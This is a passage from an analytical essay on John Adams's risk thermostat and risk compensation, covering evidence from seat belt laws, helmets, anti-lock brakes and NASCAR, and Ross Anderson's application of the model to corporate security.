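# John Adams's risk thermostat and the risk compensation argument

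## How the risk thermostat works

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk when they feel better protected. For example, a driver with good brakes waits longer before braking, and a climber on a rope tries moves that few would attempt without one. Where this happens, a safety measure reduces harm by less than its designers calculated. Economists call the shortfall the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's study of American car safety rules. Most of the dispute over its size has concerned seat belts, helmets and other road safety measures. The argument has since been applied to computer security, by the engineer Ross Anderson among others, and to the safety of artificial intelligence.

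People who invoke risk compensation often treat three claims as one: that people respond to protection, that their response cancels the benefit, and that it makes things worse. Evidence that drivers speed up a little in safer cars supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that safer cars save no lives.

The best-known model of the process is the risk thermostat of John Adams (1938–2024), a geographer at University College London. Adams came to the subject through transport. He sat on the original board of the environmental group Friends of the Earth in the early 1970s and represented it at public inquiries, where he opposed the government's road plans. In *Risk*, Adams (1995) set out to explain why so many accidents still happen despite better roads, stricter rules and fail-safe devices, a question that baffles safety officials. He begins by arguing that officials try to reduce risk,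 whereas ordinary people, whom he calls freelance risk managers, weigh it against what they hope to gain.

### Round the loop

*Risky Business* (Adams, 1999) assumes that everyone has some propensity to take risks. This propensity varies from person to person and rises with the rewards on offer, so a driver who is late for a wedding will accept more danger than on a Sunday outing. Taking risks sooner or later leads to accidents, because every risk carries some chance of a bad outcome. People's perception of danger is then shaped by their own accidents and those of others. *Risk and Culture* (Adams, 2016) adds television and a mother's warnings to these influences. When perceived danger and the propensity to take risks are out of balance, people change their behaviour to restore the balance, and the new behaviour brings its own rewards and accidents.

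Adams compares risk-taking to home heating. A person's propensity to take risks is the setting on the thermostat dial, perceived danger is the thermometer reading, and behaviour is the boiler. Some people set the dial higher than others, but nobody can set it to zero, since even staying in bed carries some risk.

A driver takes a sharp bend at 50 kilometres an hour. That speed reflects the rewards of going faster, perhaps arriving on time or impressing a passenger, and the harms the driver fears, which may be death, a repair bill or embarrassment. It also reflects the driver's judgement of the road surface, camber, tyres and brakes. If engineers straighten the bend, driving at 50 feels safer, but the reasons for hurrying haven't changed. The driver therefore speeds up, say to 65, until the road feels as dangerous as it did before. In *Risk*, Adams gives the straightened bend as a standard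 example of what his theory explains.

An engineer who estimated the benefit by assuming that everyone would still drive at 50 has overestimated it. The size of the error depends on the driver's judgement, because the thermostat responds to perceived danger. If the driver judges the new road correctly, the actual risk may return to its old level. A driver who thinks the road is safer than it is will end up in more danger than before, and one who doesn't notice the improvement will keep its full benefit.

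A second car complicates the process because each driver's behaviour becomes part of the other's surroundings. One motorist can delay another by getting in the way, or frighten a stranger into braking by wandering across the road. Each response changes the situation, and the other driver then responds to the change. The driver who now leaves the straightened bend at 65 has increased the danger to anyone coming the other way, who never agreed to the exchange of safety for speed.

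Adams then replaces the two cars with a truck and a cyclist. Both people have thermostats, but a collision that could kill the cyclist would do little more than scratch the truck, so the cyclist bears nearly all the consequences of a misjudgement. If the truck gets better brakes and its driver uses them to go faster, the driver benefits while the cyclist is put in more danger. This is risk transfer, a shift of harm from the people a measure protects to others. Adams uses the truck driver to represent anyone who controls a large risk but is well protected from it, such as those who decide on the safety of consumer goods, working conditions or big construction projects.

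The weaker party often adjusts by withdrawing, which distorts the accident record. Adams observes that on many fast residential roads, parents forbid their children to cross, old people are afraid to, and fit adults cross quickly and carefully. Few people get hurt, so highway engineers class the road as safe. By his account, about a third as many children died on British roads in the late 1990s as in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic and a national speed limit of 20 miles an hour. He attributes this to parents no longer letting their children out. On this reasoning, a road can have few casualties because people have already responded to its great danger.

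Adams says that insurers know risk compensation as moral hazard. His examples are a householder who is less careful about locking up once the contents are insured and a driver who drives less carefully when wearing a seat belt. Both have less to lose from carelessness, but Adams is using the term loosely, since economists usually keep it for cases where another party pays. Insurance moves the cost of a burglary to someone else, whereas a seat belt makes the injury itself less likely.

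### Wilde's risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde had already proposed a similar but stricter theory. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety, illustrates the idea with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as the ordinary kind. Smokers whose wish to stay healthy has not changed smoke twice as many, so deaths per smoker stay the same even though deaths per cigarette fall by half.

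The target level of risk depends on the expected benefits and costs of risky behaviour and of safe behaviour. For a driver, these might be the minutes saved by speeding, the fine for it, a bonus for a year without a claim, and the tedium of keeping to the limit. The target is the level of risk at which the driver expects the greatest net benefit from travelling. Drivers compare it with the risk they perceive and adjust their behaviour. The actions of all drivers in a jurisdiction over a year produce its accident toll, and news of that toll, after some delay, changes the risk that the survivors perceive.

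Wilde predicts from this that, averaged over time, the accident rate per hour on the road does not depend on the design of vehicles, the quality of roads or the skill of drivers. The rate per kilometre may well fall, because people use better roads and cars to drive faster and farther. A measure that doesn't change the level of risk people accept can alter the hourly rate only until they realise they have misjudged the danger. Wilde's favourite example is the change from left-hand to right-hand driving in Sweden and Iceland. Serious accidents dropped sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. Wilde argues that reducing accidents permanently requires changing the target level of risk, for example by rewarding workers for accident-free performance. His *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved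 safety* also uses the target to explain why road deaths per head rose and fell with the economy in seven countries.

Adams's view was close to this position but not identical. In *Risk compensation processes and their implications*, Adams (1994) called his model a form of risk homeostasis theory and reduced it to four assumptions: people have a propensity to take risks that varies and responds to rewards; their experience of accidents informs their perception of danger; they balance that perception against their propensity; and those who take more risks have, on average, more accidents. These assumptions don't include a target accident rate or a unit of exposure such as the hour, and they don't guarantee that the balancing succeeds. People in Adams's model only try to keep their feeling of danger at a tolerable level, whereas Wilde's theory includes a number that should stay constant.

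Adams sometimes went beyond the weaker claim. In *Risky Business* he writes that behavioural responses "routinely offset" safety measures that don't change people's thermostat settings, and that these responses restore the level of risk people were content with before. This differs from Wilde's conclusion only in the unit of measurement. Adams's two images also have different implications. A thermostat returns a room to its set temperature, which suggests that people give up all of a safety gain, but someone who balances danger against reward need not give up all of it.

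In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Leonard Evans, a General Motors researcher and severe critic of risk homeostasis, describes how economists would treat the driver's choice. A rational driver given a safer car takes part of the improvement as shorter journey times and keeps the rest as safety. This balancing offsets only part of the improvement, and a complete offset would require something more.

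### Degrees of compensation

Evans also supplies a formula that keeps the possibilities apart:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change in safety

Engineers calculate the expected change by assuming that nobody behaves differently. The feedback parameter *f* measures how much people change their behavior. Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and a new device would save 200 of them if everyone kept driving as before.

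| Response | Value of *f* | Deaths a year with the device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 |
| Partial compensation | −0.5 | 900 |
| Full compensation | −1 | 1,000 |
| More than full compensation | −1.5 | 1,100 |

Values above zero are possible too: if the device made people more careful, it would save more than 200.

Evans reviews real cases from traffic studies. In an experiment on private roads, Evans and a colleague asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching one. In a car that accelerated faster, the drivers could have gained half a second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about three quarters of the gain. The result was worse for painted pedestrian crossings. A five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings found that drivers struck about twice as many pedestrians on the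 marked ones, relative to the number crossing. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians more confident, although approaching drivers had done nothing to justify it.

The value of *f* also depends on whose deaths are counted. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 dead were in cars and 300 were on foot or on bicycles, and that the device protects only people in cars. After its introduction, 600 people die in cars and 400 die outside them. Among car occupants, the device has saved 100 of the 200 lives it was expected to save, so compensation is partial. Among all road users, compensation is full because total deaths are still 1,000, with 100 more pedestrians and cyclists killed than before. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the device worked without either being mistaken.

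### Which risks the thermostat can register

The risk thermostat depends on people perceiving danger, and there are many dangers they cannot perceive unaided. Adams therefore sorts risks into three overlapping kinds. People perceive some risks directly, as when they climb a tree, ride a bicycle or drive a car, and manage them by instinct and experience rather than calculation. They perceive others only through science. Adams (1997), in *Hard facts and erratic people*, concedes that his model cannot function properly in such cases until someone has explained the danger. For example, villagers who do not know that their well carries cholera have no reason to avoid it. Similarly, Evans knows of no car safety change invisible to road users, such as a strengthening beam inside a door, that produced a measurable response from them.

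Once science has made a danger visible, the thermostat's feedback loop can start. Vaccinated tourists travel to places they would once have avoided and are exposed to other diseases there. The Davy lamp burned at too low a temperature to ignite methane, so mine owners used it to open seams full of the gas. They got more coal, but explosions and deaths followed.

Virtual risk is Adams's term for a risk on which scientists do not or cannot agree. In 1995 a British government committee warned, on preliminary evidence, that a new contraceptive pill doubled the chance of blood clots. This would have meant about two extra deaths a year. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Adams cites an estimate of 8,000 additional abortions. Later research cast doubt on the danger, but believing in it had real consequences. The boundary of the category is open to argument. Adams still counted global warming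 as a virtual risk in 2016, long after climate scientists had overwhelmingly agreed that human activity was causing it.

Adams argues that people rely on their general outlook where evidence is lacking. He borrows a typology of outlooks from the anthropologists Mary Douglas and Michael Thompson and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It sorts outlooks by how much imposed rules constrain people and how much group loyalty matters to them. Each outlook has a corresponding picture of nature as a ball in a landscape.

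- Individualists, with few rules and weak group ties, see the ball resting at the bottom of a cup. Nature forgives mistakes, and whatever nobody has proved dangerous they treat as safe.
- Egalitarians have strong group ties and little respect for imposed rules. Their ball sits on top of an upturned cup, and they want proof of safety first.
- Hierarchists value both rules and the group. They believe the ball will stay put within limits, which experts should find and regulators enforce.
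- Fatalists live under rules that others make and belong to no group with a say in them. They cannot tell where the ball will roll and see little point in trying to steer it.

In the later version of the diagram, these outlooks act as filters on both sides of the thermostat, affecting how a person sees rewards as well as dangers. The same person may use different filters in different settings, so the outlooks are not fixed personality types.

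An individual weighs the rewards of a risk against its dangers, but Adams argues that institutions separate the two. A company or ministry makes a safety department responsible for the dangers and leaves the rewards to others, often in marketing. When Adams put this to the risk managers of a large firm, one replied gloomily that colleagues called them the "sales prevention department". In Adams's view, such managers try to eliminate accidents, as Shell said it aimed to do, without seeing what people hoped to gain by taking risks. Behaviour that undoes their work therefore looks to them like stupidity. Adams describes the division of responsibilities fairly, but he does not show that a department devoted only to reducing accidents must fail to reduce them.

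### Whether anyone can test it

Adams himself conceded the most serious objection, that nobody can measure a propensity to take risks directly. Researchers do not even agree on what the units would be. In practice they infer the propensity from accident records, for example by taking young men's higher crash rate as evidence that young men seek risk. But a crash may equally come from misjudging the danger, which nobody can observe directly either. Adams points out that when a racing driver hits the wall at 200 miles an hour, no objective test can distinguish a mistake from a gamble that failed. The account is circular if accidents are the evidence for the propensity and the propensity then explains the accidents.

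Adams (1988), in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, made the same criticism of Wilde's theory, calling it "plausible but untestable". He argued that target levels of risk cannot be measured and that no index captures every kind of accident loss, from a bent bumper to a death. Evans is harsher, arguing that the original claim was testable and failed, and that its defenders then revised it until no observation could count against it. American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. For deaths per hour to have stayed level, average speeds would have had to rise more than tenfold. The defence in the ILO Encyclopaedia is that deaths per head of population showed no downward trend, after allowing for periods of high unemployment. But people came to spend far more hours in cars over the century, so a steady death rate per head would suggest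 a falling rate per hour.

Experiments have not removed the difficulty. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes and colleagues report a simulation in which people overcompensated on particular driving behaviours, and they count this as support for Wilde. But Wilde's theory holds that risk returns to its target, so an overshoot should count against it unless some other behaviour makes up the difference.

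Evans's figures do not refute Adams's looser model, because it never specified a rate that had to stay constant. The model still predicts how behaviour will change and who will be put in danger, which is the best reply to the charge that it is empty. If people notice that they are better protected, and their appetite for risk has not changed, the model predicts that they will drive faster or brake later, and never more cautiously. The added danger should fall on those the measure does not protect, which for a seat belt law, such as Britain's of 1983, means pedestrians, cyclists and passengers without belts. Researchers can test these predictions by measuring speeds and following distances and counting deaths by type of road user, without knowing how much risk anyone is willing to accept.

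The reply holds only if the investigator has reason, before seeing the results, to think that the setting did not change. Evans suggests that fastening a belt may remind drivers that they could crash and so make them more careful. If a study found that belted drivers slowed down, a defender of the thermostat could say that the reminder had lowered the setting, and Adams's own prediction about belts allows for a coincidental fall in the setting. The prediction also covers only the direction of the effect and not its size, so any value of *f* below zero satisfies it. In the example of the 1,000 road deaths, that includes both a device that saves 190 people a year and one that causes an extra 100 deaths.

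## Seat belts, helmets and the evidence for compensation

In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit new safety devices. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, checked this against the accident record in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He estimated how the death rate before regulation varied with factors including income, drinking, speed and the proportion of young drivers, then used those relationships to project the rate for the years after it.

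Total deaths were about as high as projected. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset the devices almost completely. Evans's feedback parameter, *f*, was close to −1 for all road users together, though not for people inside cars.

Peltzman's result depends on his projection of death rates without the rules. If that projection was too low, rules that saved lives would appear to have no effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found errors in the data and showed that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules existed. Economists who repeated the analysis found smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation,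 but the safety devices' own effect was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no compensation.

### The British seat belt law

Peltzman had to study several safety devices that spread slowly as people replaced their cars, whereas Britain's seat belt law changed one behaviour quickly. From 31 January 1983, people in the front seats of cars and vans had to wear belts, and wearing rates rose from about 40% to over 90%. A minister had told Parliament in 1979 that compulsion could save up to 1,000 lives a year. Parliament passed the law for a three-year trial, so its effects mattered politically as well as scientifically.

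Front-seat deaths fell by 23% in a simple comparison of the eleven months before the law with the eleven months after it. Critics objected that other things had changed too, and the Department of Transport brought in two outside statisticians. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, modelled the monthly figures for each group of road users, allowing for trend and season, and estimated how much each series changed when the law began. Evans (1991) reports their results in *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness*.

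| Road users | Change in deaths | Change in deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −18% | −23% |
| Front-seat passengers | −25% | −30% |
| Rear-seat passengers | +27% | +3% |
| Pedestrians | +8% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | +13% | +5% |

Evans averages the first two rows to get a 20% fall in front-seat deaths. He calculates that deaths should have fallen by 26% if nobody drove differently, given the protection a belt gives in a crash and the rise in wearing. His feedback formula gives an *f* of about −0.23 for those two figures, so front-seat occupants lost roughly a quarter of the expected gain. Compensation may not explain all of that loss, because observers counted belts in daylight, and Evans has American evidence that drivers wear them less at night, when many fatal crashes happen. If average wearing was a tenth lower than the surveys suggested, the shortfall nearly disappears.

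The lower rows fit Adams's argument better. The rise in rear-seat deaths was statistically significant, though some passengers who disliked belts had probably moved to the back, where the law did not apply. The rises for pedestrians and cyclists were borderline significant. Harvey and Durbin accepted that deaths had increased among people the law did not cover, but they were reluctant to attribute this to changed driving. More dangerous driving ought to increase serious injuries to pedestrians as well as deaths, and serious injuries had hardly changed.

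### Belts or breath tests

In *Risky Business*, Adams explained the fall in car deaths differently, pointing out that Britain also began a campaign against drink-driving in 1983. The government introduced evidential breath tests, police tested more drivers than ever before, and successful prosecutions rose by 31%. The proportion of dead drivers who were over the legal limit fell from 36% to 31%. Road deaths fell by 23% between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. but by only 3% at other hours, which was no more than the existing trend. Since belts protect their wearers at any time of day, Adams asked why they should have saved only people who were out during the drinking hours. He also noted that Harvey and Durbin's models contained no alcohol variable.

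The criticism of their models was fair, but the 3% figure covers everyone killed on the roads. The people the law affected made up about 37% of those deaths, so a 20% fall among them would lower the total by only about 7%. Ordinary variation, or a rise in pedestrian deaths, could hide much of that reduction.

Broughton (1990), in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, separated the effects of the two measures by treating the hours from 4 a.m. to 10 p.m. as a control period. Few drivers drink then. In 1987, 1.4% of drivers involved in accidents during these hours failed a breath test, against 13.7% late at night. Deaths of car occupants in the control period still fell by about a fifth in early 1983, both in towns and on faster roads, and the drink-driving rules can't explain much of that fall.

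Broughton, who worked at the government's road research laboratory, estimates that among all road users, seat belts prevented about 370 deaths in the first year and the drink-driving rules about 65. The 90% confidence intervals for both estimates include zero. The evidence for belts is stronger for deaths and serious injuries combined, where the interval is 2,750 to 9,260 prevented.

Broughton found no significant change in pedestrian casualties. An earlier official report had found increases of 4% to 7%, but it assumed a straight-line trend, although pedestrian casualties had been rising and falling over several years. Broughton therefore dismisses the claim that belts endangered pedestrians. This goes too far, because the best estimate for pedestrian deaths outside the drinking hours was a 5% increase, or 82 deaths in a year, with an interval from a 3% fall to a 15% rise. Those figures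 are consistent with either a modest transfer of risk to pedestrians or no transfer at all.

### The 25% jump

Adams later relied on a different statistic. In *Risk and Culture* he writes that after the law, the ratio of vulnerable road users killed to "those best protected in cars wearing seat belts" rose 25%. *Seat belts* shows that he actually divided the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed by the number of all car occupants killed, belted or not. By his figures, the ratio rose from 0.81 in 1982 to 1.00 in 1983.

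The ratio of pedestrian and cyclist deaths to deaths in cars rises when fewer people die in cars, even if the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed stays the same. If belts cut deaths in cars by 20% and nobody drives differently, for example, the ratio rises by 25%, because 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. A belt law that worked as its supporters hoped would therefore produce the rise that Adams offers as evidence against it.

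Ministers gave Parliament the figures needed to work out how much of the real increase came from each side of the ratio. The table combines figures from Hansard (1987) and Hansard (1996), the official record of parliamentary debates and answers. The resulting ratios are slightly higher than Adams's but rise by much the same amount.

| Deaths in Great Britain | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
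| Car occupants | 2,287 | 2,443 | 2,019 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 2,184 | 2,163 | 2,237 |
| Ratio | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

Between 1982 and 1983 the ratio rose by 25%. The fall in car deaths alone would have raised it by 21%, and the extra 74 deaths among pedestrians and cyclists account for the rest. Adams himself argues that 1982 was abnormal, with an unexplained rise in late-night deaths that made the following year's fall look larger than it was. If so, that rise also made the 1982 ratio unusually low. Measured from 1981 instead, the ratio rose by 16%.

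The same parliamentary answer contains better evidence for risk transfer. Pedestrian deaths in accidents involving cars rose by 12% between 1982 and 1983, from 1,217 to 1,362, while total pedestrian deaths on the road rose by only 2%. We would expect this pattern if car drivers in particular had become less careful. But the 1982 figure was the lowest for years. Cars were involved in 1,374 pedestrian deaths in 1979, when most drivers did not wear seat belts, and 1,258 in 1985, when the law was still in force.

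Some supporters of the law came to accept that it had led to deaths outside cars. Adams quotes a 2008 article by Richard Allsop and colleagues, written to rebut him, which put the net saving in the first year at 164 lives after subtracting extra deaths among vulnerable road users. Adams observed in *Seat Belts* (2008) that the argument had moved from whether compensation happens to whether it is partial, complete or more than complete. He also objected that, whatever the net figure, the people saved were in cars while those killed were pedestrians and cyclists, who could not be compensated for their deaths.

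The same year, the Department for Transport announced that the law had saved 60,000 lives in 25 years. Adams (2008) rightly ridiculed this claim in *Myth Inflation*. It amounts to 2,400 lives a year, about as many people as died in cars in the last year before the law. Adams discusses a research paper with a similar total, which estimated how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt and everyone had driven the same way. Treating that estimate as the law's effect credits the law with saving people who would have worn belts anyway, and assumes that wearing a belt does not change how people drive.

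### Belt laws in other countries

Adams emphasizes Evans's admission that Britain was almost the only place where the effect of a belt law could be measured directly. He asks why, if belts are so effective, more than 80 other jurisdictions showed no effect. Evans answers that a typical law raised belt wearing from about 20% to 40%, which should cut deaths among the people covered by 6.7% and total road deaths by about 3%. In a state with a few hundred road deaths a year, a drop that small could not be distinguished from normal yearly variation.

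The expected effect of a seat belt law is small partly because the first people to obey it tend to be fairly careful already. Protecting them saves fewer lives than protecting the same number of average drivers. Evans, who calls this selective recruitment, found that unbelted drivers were on average 53% more likely to crash than belted ones. A disappointing result therefore does not by itself show that anybody started driving worse.

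Pooling data from the American states avoids the problem of small numbers. Four such analyses found that deaths among people covered by the belt laws fell by 6% to 9%, and that the risk to other road users did not change. Evans's equation gives a fall of 9.7% for the same rise in belt wearing. Switzerland introduced a belt law in 1976, dropped it in 1977 and brought it back in 1980, and Evans reports clear effects on casualties at each change.

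Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested for compensation more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. If belts make drivers less careful, pedestrian deaths should rise with belt use. But causation may also run the other way, because people may buckle up more when the roads are dangerous. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav used the changes in belt use that the laws caused. They could reproduce some of the signs of compensation that earlier researchers had found in similar data, but once they allowed for reverse causation, belt use had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

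Mandatory seat belt laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 4% to 6% between 1983 and 1997. Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced that result in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, then added data up to 2019 and used newer methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and over time. They found that laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted reduced these deaths by 5% to 9%.

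Casualty figures show compensation only indirectly. In *Mandatory belt use and driver risk taking* (1984), Adrian Lund and Paul Zador observed drivers instead. They compared Newfoundland, where a new law raised belt use from 16% to 77%, with Nova Scotia, which had no law and where use barely changed. In both provinces they recorded speeds, following distances, whether drivers stopped at amber lights, and how readily they turned left across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways. However, a 1994 experiment that compared the same people with and without belts found that they drove faster and less carefully when belted. Individual drivers may therefore compensate, but too little or too briefly for the effect to show up in traffic.

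### Helmets

Repeals of motorcycle helmet laws test risk compensation in reverse, by removing a protection. In 1976 the US Congress stopped penalising states that had no helmet law, and over the next few years about half the states repealed theirs. If riders compensated fully, those who stopped wearing helmets would have ridden more cautiously and deaths would not have changed. Evans compared each of these states with those that kept their laws. Deaths rose in 24 of 27 comparisons, by 25% on average. He had expected a rise of about 18%, based on the number of riders who stopped wearing helmets. Other estimates of the increase range from 7% to 40%, and Adams argued that the data behind the highest estimate could also support one close to zero.

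The best-known experiment on bicycle helmets measured how drivers behave around cyclists. For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), the psychologist Ian Walker rode through English traffic on a bicycle fitted with a distance sensor, sometimes wearing a helmet and sometimes not. Over about 2,500 overtakings, drivers passed him 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore the helmet, out of a typical gap of 1.2 to 1.3 metres. They may have taken it as a sign that he was experienced or better protected. Both explanations concern the drivers' caution rather than the cyclist's. Walker was also the only rider, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet.

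Jake Olivier and Scott Walter (2013) reanalysed Walker's data and found no significant association between helmet wearing and passes closer than one metre. Walker replied that sorting distances into just two groups discards information and makes a real difference harder to detect. Drivers may well have left slightly less room when the rider wore a helmet, but most of the difference was between gaps that were already fairly wide, and nobody has shown that it leads to more collisions.

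In a laboratory experiment, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 adults that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study and mounted the equipment on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The participants then played a computer game in which each puff of air into a balloon earned money but could burst the balloon and lose the winnings. Those wearing helmets took more risks. This is hard to explain with the risk thermostat, since a helmet offers no protection against losing money in a game. If the result holds up, it suggests that wearing protective clothing makes people bolder, rather than that they weigh up how much safer they are.

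Studies of actual cyclists give little support to either idea. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019). Eighteen found no sign that helmet wearers took more risks, three had mixed results, and two supported compensation, both from the same laboratory. In many of the 23 studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than cyclists without helmets. This isn't conclusive, because cautious people are more likely to buy helmets, which could mask a small increase in risk-taking when they wear them. Experiments avoid that problem. In one, regular helmet users rode more slowly when they had to ride without one, while people who didn't normally wear helmets rode at the same speed either way.

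### Where compensation is large

The clearest case of drivers responding strongly to protection comes from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, which made head and neck restraints compulsory in 2001 after the driver Dale Earnhardt died. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' is racin'"*, found that drivers then crashed more often but suffered far fewer serious injuries. In the terms of the feedback formula, *f* for injuries was well below zero but above −1, because drivers offset some of the added protection, but not all of it, by racing harder.

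Racing drivers know what equipment they are wearing, can win prize money and points by overtaking one more car, and face no speed limit. Ordinary motorists also notice when they put on a seat belt, but they have less to gain from driving faster, perhaps a minute or two on the way to work, and other traffic and the police limit how much faster they can go. Hidden protection, such as Evans's door beams, produced no measurable response.

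Anti-lock brakes fall in between. They stop the wheels locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. The driver can feel the difference on a slippery road without crashing. When a Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet, those cabs crashed about as often over three years as otherwise identical cabs without them. Studies in several countries found that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, followed more closely and braked later. Taxi drivers also have a reason to use better brakes this way, because a quicker journey leaves time for another fare.

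Compensation appears to be larger when people notice the protection, gain something by taking more risk, and are free to change what they do. These conditions come from comparing very different groups of people, so they are only a rough guide to where compensation is likely and cannot predict its size.

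## Ross Anderson's use of the model in security engineering

Ross Anderson (1956–2024), a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, wrote *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook on protecting systems from fraud and attack. He drew on Adams in the first edition (2001) and again in the third (2020). He usually applied the risk thermostat to companies, whose managers decide how much to spend on security and how much loss to accept.

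Like Adams, Anderson distrusted safety specialists who ignore rewards. In *Management Issues*, a chapter of the first edition, he imagines a company with sales of $10 million, profits of $1 million and theft losses of $150,000. A security consultant might offer to stop the theft and so raise profits by 15%. But if the company could double its sales at the same margins, profits would rise by 85% even if thefts tripled, so accepting more theft for this reason would not be careless.

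### The complacency cycle

Anderson's main example of carelessness is phone fraud against the "Baby Bells", the regional US phone companies created by the break-up of AT&T in 1984. In any one year, he writes, fraud was badly hurting one of them. Its managers hired experts and got the fraud under control, and the fraudsters moved on to another company. Over the next six years the first company gradually became less careful, until fraud badly hurt it again. Anderson calls this the complacency cycle and describes it as the corporate form of the risk thermostat. He gives no figures for the companies' losses or security spending.

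Anderson also distinguishes systems that settle from systems that oscillate. His example of settling is road deaths, because he believes drivers return to their old level of risk and stay there. His example of oscillation is the Baby Bells' losses, which rose and fell. He doesn't explain the difference, but delay is a likely cause. A driver who takes a bend too fast feels it at once, whereas a company may discover a fraud months later and then need more time to hire people who can stop it.

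An invented example, not Anderson's, shows how delay can do this. Suppose a company's yearly losses are 10 minus its level of care, and its managers tolerate losses of 4. At the end of each year they raise care by the amount losses exceeded 4, or cut it by the amount losses fell below 4. If the managers' figures are up to date, a company that starts with care of 7 has losses of 3, cuts care to 6 and stays there.

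Now suppose the figures arrive a year late. The managers follow the same rule but apply it to the previous year's losses. If the level of care is 7 in each of the first two years, it then moves in a repeating cycle.

| Year | Care | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |

In year 3 losses are exactly what the managers will tolerate. But the managers are looking at the figures for year 2, when losses were only 3, so they cut care again. They start to raise care only at the end of year 5, and then they overshoot. Nobody's attitude to risk has changed, so a company can go through what looks like a complacency cycle without anyone becoming complacent. But delay alone doesn't guarantee a lasting cycle. If the managers corrected only half of the gap each year, the swings would shrink and care would settle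 at 6.

The example assumes, as Wilde does, that the target is fixed, so compensation is complete. If a new tool cut losses by 2 at every level of care, the managers would reduce care until losses were back at 4.

### Not enough attacks

Anderson suggests that this kind of feedback may limit how well any defence can work. A good defence reduces attacks until "there are not enough attacks" to keep it in working order. The sentries fall asleep, false alarms swamp the real ones, or managers cut the budget to a dangerous level. He is thinking of burglar alarms and of intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. He sees no obvious way for technology to shift the point at which progress stops.

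Managers who cut the budget because nothing has gone wrong lately fit the thermostat, since they are trading protection for money. False alarms are a different problem. Suppose an alarm sounds at every attempted burglary and also sounds by mistake 100 times a year. With 100 attempts a year, half of the alarms are real, but with 10 attempts only one in eleven is. Guards who then respond slowly do so because they have learned that the alarm is usually wrong, not because they feel safe and accept more risk. A more accurate alarm would help even if their appetite for risk stayed the same.

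Real failures have become too rare to keep engineers alert and in practice, so companies now cause some deliberately. *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter of the third edition, describes how Netflix began taking down its own servers and routers to check that its recovery systems worked. Such fire drills are now standard in the industry and can involve shutting down a whole data centre.

### Why established organisations become too cautious

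Anderson also uses Adams's cultural outlooks to explain why companies can swing from taking risks to avoiding them too much, and less often back again. In his account, individualists start companies, but hierarchists usually come to dominate the bureaucracy, and they are more cautious than rational economics would recommend. In *Psychology and Security Resource Page*, he credits Adams with the point that people who end up in risk management jobs tend to be more cautious than average.

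Anderson gives NASA as an example. When the Defense Department withdrew from Space Shuttle operations, a new security team took over at Mission Control in Houston. The team was independent of both the developers and the operators, and its demands had less and less to do with budgets or with running the Shuttle. Anderson writes that the rest of the organisation eventually had to overthrow the team to get anything done.

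Anderson treats the outlooks as personality types, which Adams did not, but his own material suggests a simpler explanation, that people's decisions about risk depend on what their department is responsible for. Marketing often gets the credit for higher sales while finance is left with the bad debts, the same split between rewards and dangers that Adams saw in institutions. Anderson found that the online retailers with the best results were those whose fraud team reported to sales rather than finance. A typical British retailer might refuse 4% of orders as suspicious, and cutting that to 3% brings in 1% more sales. A sales director will see this as an opportunity, whereas a finance director is more likely to see the fraud team as a cost. If moving a team to another department changes its decisions, personality can't fully explain them.

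The complacency cycle and the account of hierarchists taking over may also explain too much between them. The first fits a company that relaxes and the second fits one that tightens up, but neither helps an observer predict which a particular company will do.

### Bigger software projects

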